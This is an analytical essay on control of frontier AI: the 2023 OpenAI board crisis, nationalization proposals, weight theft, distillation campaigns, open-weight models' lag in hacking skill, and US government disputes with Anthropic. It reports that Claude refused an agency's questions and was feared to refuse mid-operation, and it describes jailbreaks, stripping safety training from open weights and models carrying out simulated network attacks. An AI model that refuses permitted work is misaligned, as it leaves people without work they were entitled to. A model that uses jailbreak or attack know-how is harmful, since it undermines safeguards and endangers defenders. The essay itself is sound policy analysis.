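OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the for-profit company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Sutskever, who had written the 2017 email about an AGI dictatorship with Brockman. Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

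No court overturned the board's decision to remove Altman. By Monday, though, Microsoft had offered to hire him and Brockman to run a new research group, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying that they might follow unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

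If the board had held out, it would have kept the weights, the company's name and its contracts, but had few people to improve the models or keep the service working. Its authority depended on employees being willing to carry out its decisions, much as Musk had suggested to his co-founders in 2017.

The staff could not have done it alone, however. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had the chips, a licence to OpenAI's technology and the money to employ all of them. Without Microsoft's offer, 700 people would have been looking for work at many different companies. Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode is good evidence that legal control of a laboratory can fail, but weaker evidence that the researchers are in control, because they won together with the company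 that supplied their compute.

Smaller protests have had mixed results. Sastry and colleagues cite Project Maven, a military contract that Google gave up in 2018 after its employees objected. In 2024, when Google staff held sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, the company dismissed about 50 of them and kept the contract. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). A resignation like this can draw attention, but a company can replace a single researcher.

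### What a government would get by nationalizing a laboratory

Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not hold. If the US government agreed and took over OpenAI or Anthropic, it would receive some of the inputs (compute, data and talent) in much better condition than others.

| Item | What the government would get | What it might not get |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and board seats | The right to appoint managers and set policy | Staff who carry the policy out |
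| Chips and data centres | Mostly contracts to rent them | The machines, which cloud companies own |
| Model weights | A complete copy, ready to run | Copies that others already have, and the next generation of models |
| Code and training methods | Everything that anyone wrote down | The judgment of the people who wrote it |
| Data | Stored text, user records and training environments | New records from customers who leave |
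| Staff | Their employment contracts | The staff, who can resign |
| Customers | Existing contracts and revenue | Foreign customers who don't want a US government supplier |

Of these assets, the model weights would be the easiest for the government to take over and the staff the hardest. Some researchers might prefer working for a government to working for Altman, but others would quickly get offers from Google. Many are foreign citizens and could have trouble getting security clearances. To secure access to the chips, the government would also have to make demands on Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which are much larger companies with millions of other customers.

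It would not exclude others either, since the remaining laboratories would keep working. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a way to deal with them without buying anyone. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. A president might use it to reserve so much compute for a government project that no one else in the country could do a frontier training run, though foreign laboratories would be unaffected. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

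Proposals in 2026 were mostly milder. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would put half the stock of the large AI companies into a public fund with voting rights and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Under this plan the government would not have to buy the shares. The article puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, so buying half their stock would cost almost $2 trillion at market price. President Trump said that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, which also reports that the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel had grown from $10 billion to about $50 billion in less than a year. Altman had said in March that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according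 to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Supporters give several reasons for public ownership, which require different items in the table. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes the case that the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made in May. They argue that the public should share the profits because it paid for much of the underlying research and produced the training data. Shares without votes would be enough for that. They also worry that a few firms will turn their wealth into political power. To prevent this, the government would need votes, and people would have to trust it with the same power. Their safety argument would require the most. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which can also do great harm as well as good and which states tightly control. A state that wanted that kind of control over AI would need the weights,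 enough loyal staff to run a laboratory safely, and some way to restrain everyone else.

Khanna replies that uranium is a physical substance that guards can fence off, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to "millions of laptops". That is right about published methods and open-weight models, but less convincing about the newest models, which need data centres that inspectors can find about as easily as a reactor. Khanna puts chips in a separate layer of the industry and recommends export controls and testing standards for them, not public ownership. He also expects that a state-run laboratory would be slower and produce less capable AI, though some supporters of nationalization would be happy with slower progress.

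Adam Thierer objects more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts share purchases and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalization, and thinks that nationalization of any kind replaces competition with officials' guesses about which firms and methods deserve support. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a reason to regulate it leniently, and perhaps to regulate its rivals harshly. Thierer would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulation. These could meet the demand for a share of the profits, but would leave the same people running the laboratories.

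Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks governments will gradually gain influence over AI companies through small stakes, purchasing contracts, allocations of compute and vetoes on security grounds, rather than seize them. That seems more likely than a takeover, and it suits the nature of compute and talent. An official who decides which laboratory gets the next 100,000 accelerators can influence all the laboratories without the government having to employ their researchers.

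### If AI does the research

OpenAI's staff had leverage when they threatened to leave in 2023, partly because the company's models could not do its researchers' jobs. Developers now have AI agents write code and run experiments under human direction, and several hope to automate most of the remaining research work. If AI took over 90% of the work at a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, and the other 10% were still necessary, 100 people could maintain the old pace. Those 100 could also stop research by leaving, just as the 1,000 could before.

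Partial automation reduces the number of people whose loyalty a board or a government has to keep, though it still depends on its staff. It is easier to pay, persuade or replace 100 people than 1,000. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies that a government project should plan for, and wants a board to approve how much authority AI systems have over research. If AI could do all of the work, a threat to resign would have very little effect. Sutskever and Brockman predicted this in 2017, and the events of 2023 may only show that it had not happened yet.

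A laboratory that replaced its researchers with copies of an AI model would depend more on whoever supplies its chips. If each copy needs 10 accelerators, replacing 1,000 researchers with 1,000 copies would take 10,000 accelerators, and the copies would need many more for their experiments. A data-centre landlord or an export official could halt that research by cutting off access to the machines, whereas human researchers could keep thinking without them.

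People would also be able to copy research skill. A model trained on a laboratory's logs, code and discussions might pick up much of the judgment that its staff never wrote down, and store it in its weights. A government that nationalized a laboratory with such a model, or a thief who copied its files, would acquire that judgment too, provided the model would work for someone new.

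## Keeping a capability from others

A developer with enough chips, data and staff can build a new capability but can't count on being the only one to have it. Others can steal the model's weights, train their own model on its outputs (distillation), independently develop an equivalent, or download weights that a developer has published.

| Route | What the follower gets | What the first holder loses | What the first holder keeps |
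|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An exact copy of one model | Exclusion for that model, and any say over the copy | The original, and a head start on the next model |
| Distillation | A model with similar skills in the areas it asked about | Part of its lead | The weights, and the power to close accounts |
| Independent rediscovery | An equivalent model, built its own way | Its lead | Everything else |
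| Open release | A copy for anyone who wants one | Exclusion, monitoring and shut-off power | The use of the model, and any unpublished training methods |

The first holder can still use its model in all four cases, so it mostly loses the ability to exclude others. In his argument about the geniuses, Amodei assumes that other countries lack an equivalent, but any of these routes could give them one.

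### Stealing the weights

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who are not trying especially hard. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the best state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. RAND's researchers thought that no laboratory could reach level 5 yet, and that reaching it would take years and government help.

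Anthropic was still well short of that in 2026. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights, which includes engineers with the normal permissions for their jobs. This is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, except that it doesn't cover the best-placed insiders.

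One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which fill several terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than 18 days, giving the company's monitors much longer to notice.

These limits matter because Amodei worries most about powerful authoritarian states, and his own company says it can't yet defend its weights against a determined state attack. A developer with the best model might be able to keep it only from less capable thieves, and might not know if a more capable one had stolen it.

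A thief that can do its own research can continue from the leader's position and may stay close. Otherwise, it can only run the stolen file and soon falls behind again, like the government that seized the data centre.

### Distilling a rival's model

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

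| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says that the laboratories got access through resellers, whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one, and that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

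Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and other technical evidence, and that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Its post includes no reply from the laboratories.

Even if Anthropic identified the right companies, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability they gained. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the answers went into training, or how much worse the resulting models would have been without them. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, so we can infer very little about its models from the total of 16 million. A fair test would compare versions of a model trained with and without Claude's answers, but only the accused laboratories could run it.

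Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and so is not evidence that export controls have failed. This may be true, but the figures Anthropic published can't establish it, and Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these laboratories.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but can't make them equal or better. This is plausible for distillation alone, because a distiller can't start until it has access to the model. A laboratory that also had good ideas of its own might do better.

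A developer could prevent distillation by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose the revenue. A developer that sells access usually gives up some of its ability to keep the model's capabilities from others.

### Working it out independently

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret, and the secret never leaked, but the agency had it to itself for only about four years. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method without knowing of Cocks's work. Their version was the RSA algorithm, which the US government then tried to restrict.

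AI developers usually give their competitors more help than GCHQ did, because they announce what their models can do. A competitor then knows that the capability is possible and roughly what to aim for. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model, and described how it had trained it. OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the capability entirely on its own. A competitor can combine its own research with published papers, new recruits and the outputs of another company's models, and may not know which helped most.

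Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that Google had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop another laboratory from overtaking it. When a competitor catches up with a developer in that position, the developer has no theft to pursue or account to close.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can also choose to give up its power to exclude others by publishing a model's weights. It can't then recall the copies or keep their safeguards in place. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using less than $200 of computing. Tests of the published model therefore don't show how modified versions will behave, and the developer may never learn that those versions exist.

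An open release also affects developers who had no part in it. After Moonshot openly released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, no developer of a weaker closed model could still keep that model's capabilities from anyone with the hardware to run K3.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the lag back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because it counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

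Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that tests can also overstate the gap if they run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. Epoch AI can't measure models that developers keep to themselves, so the full lead of closed models may be longer than outsiders can tell.

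In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says its results don't predict other capabilities.

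Most other estimates are longer than four months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on an overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index in October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

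All these figures compare closed models with open ones, so they show roughly how long a capability takes to become available to anyone with suitable hardware. A developer's closest competitors may have it much sooner. Between early February and mid-April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models that scored within about a point and a half of one another on Epoch AI's index. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so on this evidence none of the four was keeping the others from matching its capabilities.

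### The Kimi K3 assessment

Governments tested Kimi K3, a strong open model, at about the time of its release. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The best possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

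| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

(The GLM-5.2 figure in the top row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

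The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for it is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

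On such a network, an attacker with enough compute could make up for much of the difference in the bottom row by making repeated attempts. By the formula in the previous section, a model that succeeds seven times in ten has a 91% chance of at least one success in two attempts, while a model that succeeds once in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance. On a defended network, that many failed attempts would probably reveal the attacker. Repeated attempts are also less likely to help with arbitrary code execution, where Kimi K3 had no successes.

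Kimi K3 is much closer to the leaders on general benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The article also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, whose report on the subject is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

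Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking, a possibility The Decoder raises in its headline. American companies restrict how much hacking help ordinary customers can get from their models, so a distiller would collect many good examples of coding but few of advanced attacks. The assessment did not test this explanation, and Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking.

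### Measuring exclusion as lead time

Others tend to get a capability eventually, so it is useful to ask how long exclusion lasts. Lead time, meaning how long one actor has a capability before others have an equivalent, can be used to compare the routes by which others get it. For example, a theft might cut lead time to zero, while a distillation campaign might shorten it by two months. Stating a lead time also means specifying whom a company is ahead of and at what, which a claim that the company "has" a capability can leave out.

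How much an advantage of a few months is worth depends on how fast the capability is growing. Suppose that some measure of it doubles every *D* months for everyone, and that the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader's figure is then

2^(*L*/*D*)

times the follower's at any moment. If both *L* and *D* are four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. A seven-month lag with the same doubling time gives a factor of about 3.4.

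| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11.3 |

A lag of the same length therefore matters more when progress is fast. Mowshowitz writes of Kimi K3 that the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

Combining a lag from one study with a doubling time from another may give a result that means very little. Epoch AI's four-month lag comes from an index measured in points, and an eight-point gap can't be converted into a ratio. Published doubling times usually describe a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. Estimates of the doubling time also change. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the cyber time horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months, according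 to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A seven-month lag would mean a 1.8-fold gap in time horizon under the earlier estimate and a 2.8-fold gap under the later one.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 5.7 months. The closed models were therefore ahead by a factor of about 2. But when the researchers gave one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is a factor of 3.4, as much as a seven-month lead provides when capability doubles every four months. A follower with a weaker model might therefore match a leader by using more tokens,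 if the weaker model makes equally good use of them.

### A fixed threshold

Some dangers depend on how far ahead the leader is. If two armies both use AI to plan their operations, the one with the better system may win even though both systems are excellent. Other dangers depend on whether a capability passes a fixed level, such as the skill needed to break into a badly defended hospital network. The follower reaches that level too, *L* months after the leader. By then the leader may be 3.4 times better, but that helps the hospital only if someone has used the better system to protect it.

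In their July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it network access. It reached this level while still far behind the American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar case, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in their source code before users receive the update. At the time, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

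For dangers of this sort, lead time is how long defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar skills become available without safeguards. Four months may be enough to update a browser but is probably too short to replace a hospital's old equipment.

### When a lead could widen

A single model can jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points out that no open model had skills at that level, so for a while OpenAI and Anthropic could decide who used them. But in April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic gained very little lead over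 its main competitor despite its long lead over open models.

A lead would grow steadily if the leader also improved faster than its followers, perhaps because it used its own models to speed up its research. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every three months and the follower's every four. Over a year, the leader's grows 16-fold and the follower's eightfold, so a leader that started out twice as capable ends up four times as capable. If its capability doubled every two months instead, it would end up 16 times as capable. The lead would grow this way only if the follower could not copy whatever made the leader faster, which would be hard to ensure for a whole year.

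Secrecy would help a leading developer stay ahead. If it used its best model only internally, competitors could not distil the model and would know less about what was possible. Governments can also slow competitors. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and he wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Theft of a model's weights could quickly undo much of this protection, and the developers with the longest leads would be the most attractive targets.

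### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and said that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

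He has two main fears, the first about a relative lead and the second about a fixed threshold. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that it doesn't matter whether that government publishes its weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this more likely, because nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies. He still considers it pointless to ban American businesses from using open-weight models, since law-abiding businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

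By his account, the letter's signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he agreed with much of that. He objected to their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

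Supporters of open weights can point to the summer's best-known attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Hugging Face is a software company with skilled engineers, so its success is better evidence of what open models can do for similar companies than of what they can do for hospitals.

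When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that one more open model would probably add little risk because others could already do nearly as much in biology. That is reasonable for a single release. But if each developer uses the same argument to justify publishing a model slightly better than the last, open models will keep improving, and a small improvement may eventually take one past a dangerous threshold.

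Several researchers therefore want the decision on open release to depend on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes allowing open release only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. Toh and Jain would keep open weights for less capable systems and let only vetted organizations use the most capable ones, through hosted services. Either scheme would restrain only the developers that a regulator can reach. If American laboratories withheld a model and a Chinese laboratory published an equivalent six months later, the rule would have delayed open access to that capability by six months.

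## The power to cut off access

A company that can't keep others from matching its model can usually still switch its own model off. This power lets the company block uses of its model, but doesn't guarantee the results it wants. For example, someone who can shut down a model that designs drugs can stop it from designing any, but to produce a drug they need chemists, a laboratory and a model that follows instructions. The company can also threaten to cut off access, but the threat works only against users who have no good alternative.

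Several parties usually have some power to cut off a model, and they lose much of it once people can download the weights.

| Who | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can close one account or withdraw the model from everyone | Can withhold later versions, but can't reach existing copies |
| Cloud company | Can turn off the machines that run it | Can cut off users who rent its machines |
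| Developer's home state | Can order the developer to withdraw it, even from customers abroad | Can punish people within its reach for running or sharing it |
| User's own state | Can block the service | Can seize or unplug machines on its territory |

Users of downloaded models are less independent than the right-hand column suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running Kimi K3, so most of its users will probably rent machines from a provider that can shut them off. But they can move the file to another provider, which customers of a hosted service can't do.

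### The June 2026 order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company, in a letter received on 12 June 2026, to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable, which was in wide use, and the more specialized Mythos were Anthropic's newest and most powerful models.

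Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. Customers who used Fable or Mythos through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because Anthropic, as the supplier, had to comply with the order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the models into their production work, and that this work stopped partway through.

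On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards. Foreign customers had been without it for nearly three weeks.

Both sides accept that the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things that its safeguards should prevent, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, but the company refused. He compared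 what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon, and described the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if the government held every developer to the same standard, almost none could release a new model.

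Outsiders can't settle this because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out a few days later. The tighter safeguards in July fit either account, since Anthropic may have been fixing a serious problem or making a small concession to get its product back. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. That is hard to explain if the reason for the order was purely technical, unless officials thought Fable was considerably more dangerous than Anthropic admitted.

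Amazon, which reportedly played a part in this, is one of Anthropic's main investors and rents it computing power. It could have disrupted Anthropic's business by withdrawing that computing power, at great cost to itself. If the reports are right, it instead gave the government evidence, and the government had the models switched off.

### What the order applied to

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, it can send a company a private "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security calls the use of a letter familiar but its breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world. A related rule on "deemed exports" treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting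 it to that person's country.

Export law was written for things that people send or tell to one another. To apply it to Fable, officials had to decide what they were controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What the order controls | Whom it affects | Whether export law covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, since customers never receive the file | Probably. The weights are the technology itself. |
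| Dangerous outputs | Foreigners who get, for instance, help with a cyberattack | Arguably. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Doubtful. Using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export. |

Controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak, though permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose. The exemption for foreign staff on 26 June suggests that the weights were not the government's main worry.

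Sacks's complaint was really about outputs. But a ban on dangerous outputs works only if someone can recognize them, and the same request to find and fix flaws may come from a hospital's security team or a gang. If Anthropic's filters could distinguish the two, the government could have banned particular outputs and left most foreign customers with a working model. If not, it had a reason to stop all foreign use as a precaution. The legal argument for the wider ban therefore depended on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

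Anthropic's description of the order fits the third row, which has the weakest legal basis. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The November chip rule raises a similar doubt. Anthropic still complied within hours, and no court ruled on the question before the order ended. The government therefore exercised a power it may not have had, and the legal doubt made no difference to customers.

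All three rows concern one company's models rather than the capability itself, so the order had no effect on anyone who could get similar help from another developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government wanted a model stopped in June, but earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations broke down.

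The government responded on 27 February and 3 March, when President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

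These measures could cost Anthropic a lot of money, but they couldn't give the Pentagon what it had asked for, which was Claude on its own terms. Anthropic could also refuse to sell without its two exceptions, but that didn't get it the contract it wanted. The Pentagon could still hope that the threat of a ban would make Anthropic give in, or persuade other developers not to ask for exceptions. In October, 17 former national security officials told a court that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos, a model that its own designation kept it from buying.

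Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, the California court rejected the designation under the statute about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. It also found that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is about the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate what the government buys. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that Act by two votes to one.

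The majority of the appeals court found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The court did not claim that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought this statute required malice as well.

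The case also shows that a user may be unable to use a model as it wants even if the supplier can't cut off access. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government use, after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that the training itself could limit military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. If so, the Pentagon could keep a copy on its own secure servers and still have the same complaint, because the refusals would be in the weights.

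A commander has good reason to avoid equipment that might not work when needed, but the Pentagon could have avoided that risk by buying from another supplier. Barring its contractors from using Claude goes further, and the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any American supplier that puts conditions on how the military uses its products. The former officials warned that developers might drop their safeguards to avoid the same treatment.

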